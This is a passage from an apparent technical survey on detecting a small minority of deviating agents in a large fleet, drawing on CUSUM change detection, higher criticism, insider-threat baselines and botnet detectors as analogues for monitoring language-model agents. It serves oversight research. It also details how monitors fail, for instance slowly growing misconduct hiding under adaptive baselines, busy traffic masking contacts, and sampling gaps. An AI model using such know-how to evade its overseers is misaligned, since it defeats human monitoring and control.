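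The limits of this approach come from a theory that Yuri Ingster developed in the 1990s. Let the number of deviating agents be *n* to the power 1 − β, so that a larger β means a smaller minority, and let each have an average score of √(2*r* ln *n*). As *n* grows, a test can separate a fleet with such a minority from a sound one almost without error if *r* is above this boundary:

- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
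- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1

Every test fails below Ingster's boundary. The best possible test works above it, but requires the overseer to know *r* and β in advance. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism reaches the same boundary without that knowledge. When β is above 3/4, which in a fleet of a million means fewer than about 32 deviating agents, a test that uses only the highest score also reaches the boundary in the limit of a large fleet.

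The theory describes very large fleets, and near the boundary the required size can be impractical. In a case Donoho and Jin calculated, with β = 1/2 and *r* = 0.05, the expected signal was 2.29 even with ten billion scores, below the 2.50 that noise alone typically reached. Higher criticism also assumes independent scores. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) warns that using it directly on strongly correlated data can give unsatisfactory results, though an overseer who knows the correlations can exploit them.

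Identifying every deviating agent requires much stronger signals than detecting that at least one exists. In *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions*, Gao and Stoev (2018) illustrate the difference with an internet provider that monitors many servers and may want to know whether any server is behaving abnormally or exactly which ones are. For normally distributed scores, they proved that identification by a threshold succeeds only when *r* is above (1 + √(1 − β))², and that this holds for many kinds of dependence between scores.

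The reason is easiest to see by comparing extremes. The strongest of *s* deviating agents scores about √(2 ln *s*) above their average, and the weakest about the same amount below it. To detect a small minority, the overseer needs only the strongest deviating agent to score higher than the strongest sound one. To identify the whole minority, it needs even the weakest to do so. In a fleet of a million, this gives roughly:

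| Deviating agents | Average score needed to detect them | Average score needed to identify them all |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

If only one agent is deviating, it is both the strongest and the weakest deviator, so a score high enough to detect that some agent is deviating is also high enough to identify which one. These figures are limits for large fleets. In practice, a single deviating agent among a million must have an average score of about 6.6 to be detected 90% of the time.

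The gap closes only if the evidence comes from the agents' own scores rather than from an outside sign, such as stolen records turning up for sale. In teams of language-model agents, for example, it is often obvious that a task failed but not which agent caused it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which after-the-fact analysis identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step only 14.2%.

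### Detecting a change as it happens

So far the overseer has tested a fixed number of observations after collecting them all. In practice an agent may behave well for months before it deviates, and the overseer wants to detect the change soon afterwards. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces this problem back to factory quality control. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart proposed raising an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. This works for sudden large faults but is slow to reveal small persistent ones, because it ignores all earlier measurements.

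In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time. For each agent, the overseer:

1. Starts a running total at zero.
2. Takes the next observation and calculates the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive if the observation is more typical of a deviating agent than a sound one.
3. Adds this to the total, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative.
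4. Raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold *h*, and otherwise returns to step 2.

Suppose deviation raises the average observation from 0 to 1 standard deviation. The test then adds each observation minus 0.5 to a running total, which it resets to 0 whenever the total becomes negative. Observations of 0.3, −1.1, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.2 produce totals of 0, 0, 0.4, 1.5 and 3.2, so with a threshold of 3 the test raises an alarm at the fifth observation.

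The reset prevents a long record of good behaviour from hiding a later change. Without it, a sound agent's total would fall by an average of 0.02 per observation with a shift of 0.2. After 10,000 observations the total would be about −200, and if the agent then began to deviate, the total would take about another 10,000 observations to return to zero.

Halme and Koivunen give a simple way to set the threshold. If *h* = ln γ, the average time between false alarms for one agent is at least γ observations. In a fleet of *N* agents, each one's false alarms have to be *N* times rarer to keep the same average time between false alarms anywhere, so *h* becomes ln γ + ln *N*. After a change, the total rises on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence *I*, which measures how much evidence one observation carries in favour of deviation. The delay is therefore approximately:

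delay ≈ (ln γ + ln *N*) / *I*

For a normal shift of δ standard deviations, *I* is δ²/2. With a shift of 0.2 and an average of 10,000 rounds of observation between false alarms, the delay is about 690 observations for 100 agents and 1,150 for a million. Cutting the fleet from a million to 100 would shorten the delay by 40%, while finding a measurement with twice the shift would shorten it by 75%. The company would therefore gain more from better measurements than from splitting up its fleet.

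Gary Lorden showed in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case detection delay is close to the minimum possible when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for independent observations. But both results assume that the overseer knows what sound and deviating behaviour look like. If the overseer tunes the test for a shift of 0.5 and the real shift is 0.2, the running total falls by an average of 0.025 per observation even after the agent has deviated. An alarm then depends on a chance run of high observations. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which applies CUSUM to reused reasoning in language-model agents, cites earlier work noting that the delay can exceed the time between false alarms.

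Nobody can list all the ways an AI agent might deviate, so this assumption is a serious weakness. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* avoids it by running CUSUM on "surprise", a measure of how unusual each observation is compared with healthy runs. This method needs no examples of failure, but it loses the guarantee of optimality, and its score will also build up for healthy agents that do unusual work.

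Even a delay close to the minimum may be too long. Halme and Koivunen explain that if harm grows exponentially with delay, the best procedure adds a constant to the total at every step, so that it reacts sooner. They also describe a similar method for changes that last only a short time. To catch single extreme acts, an overseer can run Shewhart's rule alongside CUSUM. Splitting the permitted false alarms equally between the two raises their thresholds only slightly.

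### Watching many agents at once

An overseer with a CUSUM for every agent has to decide how to combine them. It could raise an alarm when any one agent's evidence is strong enough, or add up the evidence from the whole fleet. In 2010, Yajun Mei proposed adding up all the CUSUMs, which works well when many agents change. Xie and Siegmund (2013) found in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* that this method detects a change slowly when few agents are affected, because the sum includes noise from all the others.

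Their alternative assumes that a small fraction of the fleet, say 10%, has changed, and it gives almost no weight to weak evidence from any one agent. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (Chan, 2015) refined the weighting and compared the rules in simulations, using a shift of one standard deviation and an average of about 5,000 observations between false alarms. The table gives the average delay.

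| Agents | Changed agents | Highest single score | Mei's sum | Chan's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 26.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 7.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 32.7 | 246.5 | 37.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 4.5 |

Watching the highest score works best when only one agent deviates. The approximate formula predicts delays of 26 and 35 observations for the two fleets, close to the simulated 25.5 and 32.7, although the simulated rule was not given the size of the shift. A hundredfold increase in fleet size adds about seven observations to the delay with this rule and nearly 200 with Mei's sum. A larger fleet therefore delays detection much more for an overseer who monitors only its total activity.

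Chan's weighted score is probably the better choice for an overseer who does not know how many agents will deviate. It takes five more observations when one agent in 10,000 changes, but over nine fewer when 100 do. In Halme and Koivunen's comparison of six rules on 100 data streams, the rules designed for small minorities likewise did best when only one stream changed and lost their advantage as more did.

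*Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) applies higher criticism to the CUSUMs instead. At each moment, the method converts every agent's CUSUM into a p-value and tests whether more of the p-values are small than chance would explain. When it raises an alarm, it lists as suspects the agents whose p-values are at or below the significance level where the excess is greatest. This could suit a case where a poisoned document reaches a few dozen sessions, though the list may include unaffected agents.

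Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that if a continuous monitor has a finite average time to a false alarm, its worst-case false discovery rate is 100%. In a fleet where nothing ever goes wrong, an overseer who waits for the first alarm will eventually get one, and it will be false. Making false alarms rarer would delay that alarm but not prevent it. Some procedures limit the false discovery rate over all time, but Halme and Koivunen note that these raise their thresholds as time passes, which makes them slow to detect a late change.

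Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error relative to the expected monitoring time. An overseer who accepts a 5% false discovery rate over an expected 1,000 rounds would set the limit at 0.00005 per round. This limit also guarantees an average of at least 20,000 rounds before a false alarm in a sound fleet. In their simulations with fixed change times, their main procedure detected more true changes, and detected them sooner, than a version of CUSUM with thresholds adjusted for time. Part of this advantage comes from requiring less evidence when several streams change, which would not help find a single deviating agent.

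All of these rules assume that the overseer can score every agent all the time. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) studies an observer that can watch only one stream at a time. This is closer to the situation of a company that can't afford to have a model read every transcript. One established strategy, which Halme and Koivunen describe, is to watch an agent until its CUSUM sets off the alarm, but to move to the next agent if the CUSUM returns to zero first. This strategy is close to optimal when false alarms must be very rare and the fleet size is fixed. But an overseer that checks 100,000 agents one by one will make on average at least 50,000 observations before it first looks at the deviating one. The delay then grows in proportion to the fleet size instead of its logarithm, so fleet size is a mild obstacle only if the overseer can afford at least a cheap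 score for every agent.

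## Behavioural baselines and the search for insiders

Even a score that takes little compute requires something to compare each agent with. Security teams have worked on this problem longest for office accounts, where they look for insiders, who misuse access their employer gave them, and masqueraders, who work through someone else's account.

An overseer can compare an account with its own past, with its peer group, or with a written specification of what the role permits. Suppose a company employs:

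- a clerk who has just moved from accounts to purchasing
- a salesperson who has copied 20 client contracts a week to a private drive since the first day at work
- an engineer who emails work files to a personal address, which the rules forbid but the whole team does

| Baseline | Clerk | Salesperson | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own past | False alarm | Missed | Missed |
| Peer group | Passes if the group is purchasing, false alarm if it is still accounts | Caught if honest colleagues copy much less | Missed |
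| Written specification | Passes if the permissions are up to date | Caught if a rule covers the copying | Caught, along with the whole team |

Comparing an account with its own past is best at revealing sudden change. If a thief logs in to the clerk's account at 3 a.m. and downloads payroll files, the activity stands out because nothing similar appears in the record. But the comparison also flags the clerk's move to purchasing, and it misses the salesperson's theft because that involves no change in behaviour.

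Comparison with peers could expose the salesperson if honest colleagues behave alike. Suppose sales staff copy an average of 30 contracts a week for legitimate work, with a standard deviation of 15, and the thief copies 50, including the 20 stolen. That is only 1.3 standard deviations above average, and about 9% of honest colleagues copy more. Peer comparison also can't detect a habit that the whole group shares, like the engineer's, and the same is true when robots compare themselves with their neighbours.

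A written specification needs no history, so it works from the first day. It flags the engineer, but it also flags the rest of the team, so it doesn't help identify a colleague who sends the same files to a competitor. If managers know about the emails and don't mind, the rule no longer describes what the overseer intends, and the engineer isn't really deviating. A specification also misses harm done through permitted actions. If sales staff may copy contracts for customer visits, each of the salesperson's copies is allowed unless a rule limits the number or the destination. For a language-model agent, the task and the list of permitted tools serve as the specification.

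### From logged events to a ranked list

Companies usually make these comparisons with software for user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), where "entities" are machines and programs. The software works roughly like this:

1. It collects events such as logins, file copies, emails and web visits, and sorts them by account and time.
2. It divides the events into windows, often of one day, and calculates features of each window, such as the number of files copied to removable drives.
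3. It fits a model of normal behaviour to past windows or to other accounts.
4. It gives each new window a deviation score.
5. It ranks the windows or accounts by score, and analysts investigate from the top.

The baseline is used in the third step, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the result. Suppose an employee copies 40 files to a USB drive on Tuesday. The employee copied more on only one of the past 250 working days (0.4%). Across the company, 1% of staff copied more that Tuesday. In the employee's own team, which is packing for a trade fair, 40% did. If the score is the negative natural logarithm of each share, it is 5.5 against the employee's past, 4.6 against the company and 0.9 against the team.

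Adding up such scores over many features assumes that the features are independent, so researchers often use models that learn how features combine. In *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, Beadles and Cain (2026) counted each type of activity in short time slots and used the counts to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar patterns well, so the reconstruction error serves as the deviation score. Because most slots are empty, an ordinary autoencoder mostly learns inactivity, so Beadles and Cain scored whether anything happened separately from how much happened.

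The largest test of these methods on real employees was part of ADAMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes more than 100 features, 28 of them ratios, such as the share of file events that involved removable drives. The researchers compared each employee's activity on a given day with the same employee's activity on other days, with that of all staff on the same day, and with that of peer groups. Some peer groups came from the staff directory, and others from an algorithm that clustered people by how they communicated and which resources they shared.

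One of their strongest models created fake user-days by drawing each feature separately from its overall distribution, and trained a classifier to separate fake days from real ones. A real day that resembles the fakes has an unusual combination of feature values, even if each value is ordinary. When the team removed 29 features that varied little and looked uninformative, the model did much worse.

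### Experiments with planted insiders

Companies rarely know which of their past records contain an insider, and those that do rarely publish the records. Researchers therefore plant insiders in their test data, and the number they plant greatly affects the reported success.

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, recorded the commands of about 70 Unix users. They used 50 as targets and inserted commands from the other 20 into the targets' records to simulate masqueraders. Each target had 5,000 clean commands for training and 10,000 for testing, in blocks of 100. The researchers ran six detectors without knowing where the masqueraders were. The 40 masquerades appeared in 29 of the 50 accounts and made up 4.74% of the data.

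Four of the detectors had a target false positive rate of 1%, but their actual rates were between 1.4% and 6.7%. The detector with the lowest rate looked for commands that were new to the account and rare among other users. It caught 39% of the masqueraders' blocks and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the others. That gives a precision of about 58%, but the precision would have been 2.7% if only one block in 1,000 had come from a masquerader.

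The test was deliberately hard, because the masqueraders were ordinary users doing ordinary work. With the false positive rate fixed at 1%, most of the detectors caught between 15% and 30% of masquerades in the first block and 40% to 50% after about ten blocks. False alarms often came in long runs, presumably because an innocent user had started on something new. These runs are a problem for an overseer who hopes to average out random variation by observing repeatedly.

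The ADAMS data came much closer to real conditions. Monitoring software recorded about 5,500 employees of an unnamed company, who produced around 5.5 million actions a day. A red team, playing the attacker, added invented misconduct to some employees' real activity. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. About 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days were malicious, which in September 2012 meant 13 users and 98 user-days.

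Senator and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random malicious day ranks above a random innocent one. Their best values were around 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. But analysts investigate the top of a list, and the September results look very different there:

| Detector | AUC | Malicious days in top 50 | In top 500 | In top 5,000 |
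|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-day model, own past | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Fake-day model, all staff on the same day | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
| Pattern of a leader recruiting colleagues to steal | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

The own-past model had the highest AUC, and the researchers preferred it. But analysts who checked its top 500 user-days that month, or about 25 each working day, would have found three malicious ones and 497 false alarms. A random selection of 500 would have contained 0.4 malicious days on average, so the model was better than chance but still not much use. The pattern detector had the lowest AUC of the three but by far the best top 500, which in October included 12 of the 44 malicious days. It was partly lucky, because the researchers had built it without knowing the red team's plan, which turned out to resemble the pattern it looked for.

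Most researchers have no access to such data, so they use the CERT dataset, which contains simulated office logs from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT centre. The centre also led the ADAMS red team. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), 70 of the 1,000 employees in release 4.2 are malicious (7%), as are 99 of the 2,000 in release 5.2 (5%). Both percentages are at least 25 times the share in ADAMS.

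*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that its system, which combines evidence from several kinds of log, identified 81% of insiders in CERT release 4.2 with a precision of 58%. These figures are consistent with flagging 57 of the 70 insiders and 42 innocent employees. The release has only 930 innocent employees, so the false positive rate is at least 4.5%. If insiders were 0.2% of staff, as in ADAMS, precision would be at most 3.5%. The paper also wrongly describes CERT as a real enterprise dataset.

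The share of malicious data can be even higher in the subset that researchers test. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, took their test windows from the 99 malicious users in release 5.2, around the time of each user's main attack, so 46% of the windows were malicious, compared with 0.013% of all activities in the release. They acknowledge that their precision doesn't reflect the full dataset's base rate. Their comparison of methods is still fair, because they tested every version of their system on the same windows.

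Beadles and Cain found the same gap between AUC and precision as in ADAMS. For an attack lasting about a day and a half, their general model had an AUC of 0.98, but its average precision across thresholds was only 0.23. Training only on short attack scenarios raised the average precision to 0.81. However, they chose the weights in their score that worked best on the test data, which inflates the results.

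Simulated staff are probably also more predictable than real ones. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises the CERT dataset for its limited range of behaviour and its lack of chat threads, support tickets and other records that modern offices produce in bulk. Beadles and Cain repeat a warning from the dataset's creators that success on it shows a method can find well-defined anomalies but doesn't predict how well the method will perform in a real company.

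### Drift and contamination

People's work changes, so the overseer has to update the baseline. But every update may add the behaviour of a deviating agent to the record of what is normal. A common method is a running average that gradually forgets old behaviour:

new baseline = (1 − *a*) × old baseline + *a* × today's count

The half-life *h* is the number of days an observation takes to lose half its weight, and *a* = 1 − 2^(−1/*h*). The early intrusion detector NIDES had a half-life setting, which Anderson, Lunt and colleagues (1995) describe in *Detecting Unusual Program Behavior Using the Statistical Component*.

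Suppose the clerk and the salesperson each normally copy ten files a day, and the software raises an alarm when a day's count is more than twice the baseline. The clerk's new job requires copying 40 files a day. In this variation on the earlier case, the salesperson starts at ten and copies 5% more each day.

| Half-life | Clerk's new job | Salesperson's growing theft |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | False alarms on 6 working days | No alarm, even at 1,300 files a day after 100 days |
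| 100 days | False alarms on 59 working days | Alarm on day 16 |

The quick baseline misses the theft because it rises along with the count. If the count grows by a fraction *g* each day, the ratio of count to baseline settles at 1 + *g*/*a*. With a ten-day half-life, *a* is 0.067, so the ratio never exceeds 1.75. The slow baseline catches the theft but flags the clerk for almost three months. No half-life solves both problems, because the count alone doesn't distinguish a promotion from a theft.

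An obvious remedy is to leave suspicious behaviour out of the update. Schonlau and colleagues tried several versions. One detector learned from a block only if its score was well below the alarm threshold. Another waited for three blocks in a row without an alarm and then learned only from the middle one.

But leaving out high scores makes the remaining training data more and more uniform, so a threshold calculated from them falls, and eventually ordinary variation sets off alarms. This affected a detector based on file compression so badly that it worked better without updates. One other detector also worked better without them. Two detectors, including the one that looked for rare commands, improved with updates despite the risk of contamination.

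None of this helps if the record was contaminated from the start, as the salesperson's was. Senator and colleagues treated all the real employees' activity as legitimate. That is reasonable when insiders are rare, but any real thief's activity would have become part of the baseline. Beadles and Cain trained their model on the insiders' normal days, leaving out each attack and a week on either side of it. They could do this only because the dataset records when each attack happened, so their model had a cleaner baseline than a real overseer could count on.

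Information from outside the logs can help more than a better half-life. If the staff directory records the clerk's transfer, the software can start a new baseline that day and use purchasing as the peer group in the meantime. The overseer can also keep a fixed copy of an old baseline and check how far each account has moved from it over a year.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors for computer networks while operators used so few. They begin by noting that machine learning is good at recognising more of what it has already seen. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect.

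That would work if the training data covered everything that innocent people do. But activity on real networks varies so much that new but innocent behaviour appears constantly, and an analyst has to spend time checking each case. Even when a detector correctly picks out something unusual, the analyst still has to work out what it means, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. The meaning depends partly on local policy, since one organisation may forbid what another allows. They still saw a place for machine learning in intrusion detection, but advised researchers to aim at a narrow, well-understood threat and to find out why a detector works when it does.

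The salesperson shows that the converse also holds, since theft can be perfectly usual for the thief.

Recent work on CERT supports the argument. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) trained a language model on text records of innocent employees' days and scored new days by how badly the model predicted them. The records covered what each person did, along with personal details such as department and simulated personality. A day could therefore score highly because it was unusual for that employee, because the employee was unlike the people in the training data, or because some fields were hard to predict.

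When Angdembay compared each insider's malicious days only with the same person's normal days, the AUC was 0.68. Leaving employees' personal details out of the score, but not out of the model's input, raised the AUC to 0.85. The original score partly measured who the employee was. This is hard to notice in the standard test, because more than 99% of its comparisons are between different people's days.

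One reply to Sommer and Paxson is to build some description of harmful behaviour into the detector. The pattern detector in ADAMS did this, and its top 500 was far better than that of the general models. In *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach*, Ben Salem and Stolfo modelled how people search for files, choosing features that might reveal intent. This makes sense because a thief in someone else's account doesn't know where anything is. But such a detector covers only the harm its designers anticipated. In ADAMS, a detector based on web activity did poorly because the planted thieves made little use of the web.

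*Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, by Young, Memory and colleagues, offers some evidence that a detector doesn't need such a narrow target. They combined many general detectors and ran them on eight months of real activity, without knowing which scenarios the data contained or when they occurred. The combination detected a large variety of the scenarios. However, the ADAMS red team based its scenarios on known insider cases, so those that were new to the developers may still have resembled past crimes.

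Language models offer another way to narrow the semantic gap, because they can assess what an event probably means as well as how rare it is. Alghamdi and colleagues had one model rate each group of ten events on 17 named risks, such as copying to removable drives or access that doesn't suit the person's role. A second model then classified the sequence of ratings. This worked much better than having a single model classify the raw logs. Showing the first model similar activity from the user's past helped mainly when that model was weak. A stronger model did about as well without the user's history, perhaps because it could already recognise signs of theft.

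*RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models cut manual log review by about 90% at the security centre of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. This answers the complaint that operators don't use such systems, but a lower workload doesn't show how many insiders the system misses.

A more modest reply is to accept the argument and use the anomaly score only to rank deviating accounts high enough for someone to look at them. Senator and colleagues treated high-ranking days as starting points for further analysis, not as findings of guilt. Most overseers ought to use the score this way, though the general ADAMS models ranked deviating accounts too low even for that. This use also limits the damage to innocent people, provided that the company separates detecting an anomaly from the inquiry that confirms or refutes it, as CERT guidance cited by Angdembay does.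 For the clerk, that inquiry could be a single call to the purchasing manager.

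## Network traffic and the single infected machine

A computer infected with malicious software usually keeps doing its owner's work while also running commands from an outsider, so nobody can explain its odd behavior the way a manager can usually explain odd activity on an employee's account.

A botnet is a group of infected computers, known as bots, that a controller uses to send spam, flood websites with traffic or steal data. In a centralised botnet, the bots get their commands from one or a few servers. In a peer-to-peer botnet, they pass commands to one another, so there is no single server to block.

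*BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (Bhilwarawala, Rongmei and colleagues, 2026) cites Mirai, a botnet first seen in 2016 that drew on hundreds of thousands of badly configured devices. But a company sees only its own network, which may contain just one infected device, and that device's extra traffic is tiny compared with everything around it. The company's computers are like a fleet of agents, and the infected one is like a compromised agent.

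### Traffic as cover

Suppose a company has 5,000 computers, each of which makes about 2,000 outside connections a day, or ten million in total. If one is infected and contacts its controller once an hour, it adds 24 connections a day, or 2.4 in every million.

An overseer who watches only the total number of connections has no realistic chance of noticing 24 extra connections a day. If connections occur independently, a daily total of ten million has a standard deviation of about 3,200, its square root. Detecting the extra connections with 90% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm would take about 400 years of data.

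Counting each computer's connections separately works much better. With a Bonferroni threshold for 5,000 computers (4.26 standard deviations), the wait depends on how busy the infected machine normally is:

| Infected machine | Ordinary connections a day | Extra traffic, in standard deviations | Days needed for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door sensor | 100 | 2.4 | 5 |
| Office computer | 2,000 | 0.54 | 107 |
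| Busy server | 50,000 | 0.11 | 2,670 |

The time needed to detect the bot is proportional to the volume of ordinary traffic, so the same bot stays hidden 20 times as long on a machine that is 20 times busier. These figures are optimistic because real traffic comes in bursts and changes with people's work. Dense traffic makes the deviating agent harder to detect here, although among connected vehicles it can also mean that more vehicles are close enough to observe the deviating one.

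### Regular timing

The hourly contacts are much easier to find if the overseer looks at their timing. For each computer and outside address, the overseer can list the connections and measure the time between them. The 2021 paper *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* describes this approach, using the average and standard deviation of these gaps and treating a low standard deviation as a sign of regular contact.

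Suppose the infected computer contacts one address repeatedly, and the gaps between contacts are always within a minute of an hour. If the contacts were random and averaged one an hour, only about 1.2% of gaps would be between 59 and 61 minutes. Six contacts give five gaps. The first gap establishes the interval, and the chance that random timing would put the other four in the same range is about one in 44 million. The computer's 2,000 other connections don't affect this calculation, because they go to other addresses.

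That rules out coincidence, but harmless software such as mail programs, clocks and update services also makes contact on a schedule. If each of the 5,000 computers runs 20 such programs, the overseer has to pick out the one connection to the controller from 100,000 harmless regular connections. *MORTON* (2020) compares several tests for regular contact, including one that checks the observed rhythm against a set of non-periodic signals. Such a test can show that the rhythm is real, but the overseer still has to find out what causes it. Discarding addresses that hundreds of other computers also contact would remove most update services, but could miss a controller that uses a popular website.

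### Sampling and the length of observation

Routers on busy links often record only a sample of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. If the company records one packet in 1,000 and each contact with the controller takes ten packets, a contact has about a 1% chance of appearing in the sample.

| Length of observation | Contacts made | Average number visible in the sample | Chance that at least one is visible |
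|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 day | 24 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 1 week | 168 | 1.7 | 81% |
| 30 days | 720 | 7.2 | 99.9% |

After a month the overseer will almost certainly have recorded the controller's address, but the hourly rhythm will not be visible in the record. Recorded contacts are on average about four days apart, so collecting six takes about 25 days instead of six hours. If the bot makes contact at fixed times, the recorded contacts will still all fall at roughly the same minute past the hour, which is a clue. If it instead waits an hour after finishing each contact, small delays will accumulate and make that pattern harder to see too.

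Sampling mainly protects quiet machines. A bot that sends a million packets in an attack would still leave about 1,000 in the sample.

An overseer can often avoid sampling by storing a short record of each connection instead of its packets. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) did this on the network of Georgia Tech's College of Computing, which carried 5 to 15 billion packets a day. The records took up at most a gigabyte a day, so keeping months of them was feasible.

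### BotHunter: following one machine

Another way to find a quiet bot is to look for the events that turned the computer into one. Gu, Porras and colleagues (2007), in *BotHunter*, built a system that collects evidence about each machine separately:

1. Sensors at the edge of the network look for five kinds of event: an outsider scans the machine for weaknesses, an outsider tries to break in, the machine downloads a program, the machine contacts a controller, or the machine scans others.
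2. The system files each warning under the machine concerned and discards old warnings.
3. It adds up the warnings' weights. An inbound scan counts for 0.09, a break-in attempt for 0.09 or 0.28 depending on the sensor, and each of the other three events for 0.34.
4. It reports an infection if there was a break-in attempt and at least one of the last three events, or if there were at least two different events among those three.

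Outsiders scan and attack most networks constantly, so these events alone must not raise an alarm. An inbound scan and a break-in attempt together score at most 0.47, which is too low to raise one even if both break-in sensors respond. A download followed by contact with a controller scores 0.69, which is high enough to raise an alarm even if the sensors missed the break-in.

In a three-week test in 2007, BotHunter detected 1,920 of 2,019 infections (95%) on a honeynet, a set of deliberately vulnerable computers. Corrupted recordings caused 86% of the misses, so the method's true detection rate may be slightly higher. But the infections were not very varied, because they all came through the same two network ports.

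On the College of Computing's network, the sensors produced about 2.6 million warnings in four months, which BotHunter reduced to 98 reports. Sixty of those involved ordinary mail or file servers, and the researchers conservatively counted all 98 as false alarms. A person can easily check that many, since they average less than one a day. But if BotHunter had also caught one real infection in those months, its precision would have been only about 1%.

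BotHunter benefits because innocent activity rarely produces several different kinds of warning at once. In a ten-day test on a laboratory network with about 130 active addresses, its only report was a false alarm. The causes were a 1.6-gigabyte file transfer, part of which happened to match a pattern for break-ins, and the download of a Windows program.

How long a detector watches also matters. One slow infection outlasted BotHunter's four-minute window, so the system reported it as two separate infections, but with a ten-minute window it reported only one. Several hours can pass between a break-in and the later events, by which time the first warning may have expired. Many of the rules for spotting a controller also depend on reading its commands, which is impossible if the bot encrypts them.

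### BotMiner: comparing many machines

BotMiner doesn't need to read the commands or see the break-in. It relies on bots in the same botnet behaving alike, and works through a day's records as follows:

1. It removes connections within the network, incomplete connections and visits to very popular websites. On the college's network this cut between 23 and 110 million connections a day to between 1 and 3 million.
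2. It combines connections that share a protocol, a source, a destination and a destination port. It describes each combination by its connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second.
3. It clusters the combinations by these measurements, which puts machines with similar communication together even if they contact different addresses.
4. Separately, it looks for machines that scan others, send spam, download programs or attempt break-ins, and clusters those that do the same thing.
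5. It gives each suspicious machine a score based on how much its clusters overlap.

The overlap between two clusters is the number of machines in both divided by the number in at least one. If four machines send spam and all four belong to a communication cluster of five, the overlap is 4/5. If only one of them belongs to a communication cluster of 200, the overlap is 1/203. The full score adds up such overlaps, including those between different kinds of suspicious activity, and can give more weight to strong signs such as spam.

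Gu and colleagues inserted recordings of eight botnets, one at a time, into a day of the college's traffic. Two were peer-to-peer, and one of those encrypted its communication. BotMiner detected all eight botnets and 372 of their 374 bots. In ten days of traffic without inserted bots, it wrongly flagged between zero and nine machines a day, with an average of about 0.5% of active machines.

The detection rate depends partly on assumptions about three botnets, which contained 354 of the 374 bots. The recording of the largest, with 259 bots, contained only communication with the controller, so the researchers assumed that BotMiner would also have clustered the bots' scanning. For the other two, which were peer-to-peer, they relied on separate runs to show that the bots' spam or scanning would be easy to spot.

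| | BotHunter | BotMiner |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Different events on one machine | Similar behaviour across machines |
| Period compared | Minutes | One day |
| Detection | 1,920 of 2,019 infections | 372 of 374 bots |
| False alarms on the college network | 98 reports in four months | 37 flagged machines in ten days |
| Can work with one infected machine | Yes | No |

The last row matters most to a company with a single infected computer. BotMiner discards every activity cluster that contains only one machine, because this greatly reduces false alarms. It would therefore discard the company's bot before comparing it with anything. Gu and colleagues define a botnet as at least two coordinated bots, and recommend systems like BotHunter for finding a single bot.

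A lone bot is probably common on small networks. If a botnet infected one computer in 10,000 at random, 95% of the 1,000-computer networks with any of its bots would have only one. Real infections often spread from one computer to its neighbours, so the true share is likely to be lower. Several companies could also pool their records to analyse isolated bots as a group, much as an AI developer can link sessions that share a purpose.

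### Tests on mixed traffic

The researchers who built BotHunter and BotMiner also designed the tests of those systems. García, Grill and colleagues (2014) tested BotHunter more independently in *An empirical comparison of botnet detection methods*. They infected computers on a Czech university network and recorded the infected machines' traffic along with everyone else's. The resulting dataset, CTU-13, has 13 scenarios, nine of them with a single infected machine. In those nine, the bot accounted for 0.06% to 1.7% of the recorded connections.

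They compared BotHunter with two systems of their own: BClus, which learns to recognise clusters of bot traffic, and CAMNEP, which combines several anomaly detectors. The five test scenarios used kinds of bot absent from BClus's training data. Each cell below gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate, with early detections counting for more.

| Scenario | Infected machines | BClus | CAMNEP | BotHunter |
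|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, six hours | 1 | 46%, 40% | 0%, 0.3% | 1%, 0.2% |
| Spam from the same kind of bot, four hours | 1 | 31%, 21% | 0.4%, 0.1% | 2%, 0.1% |
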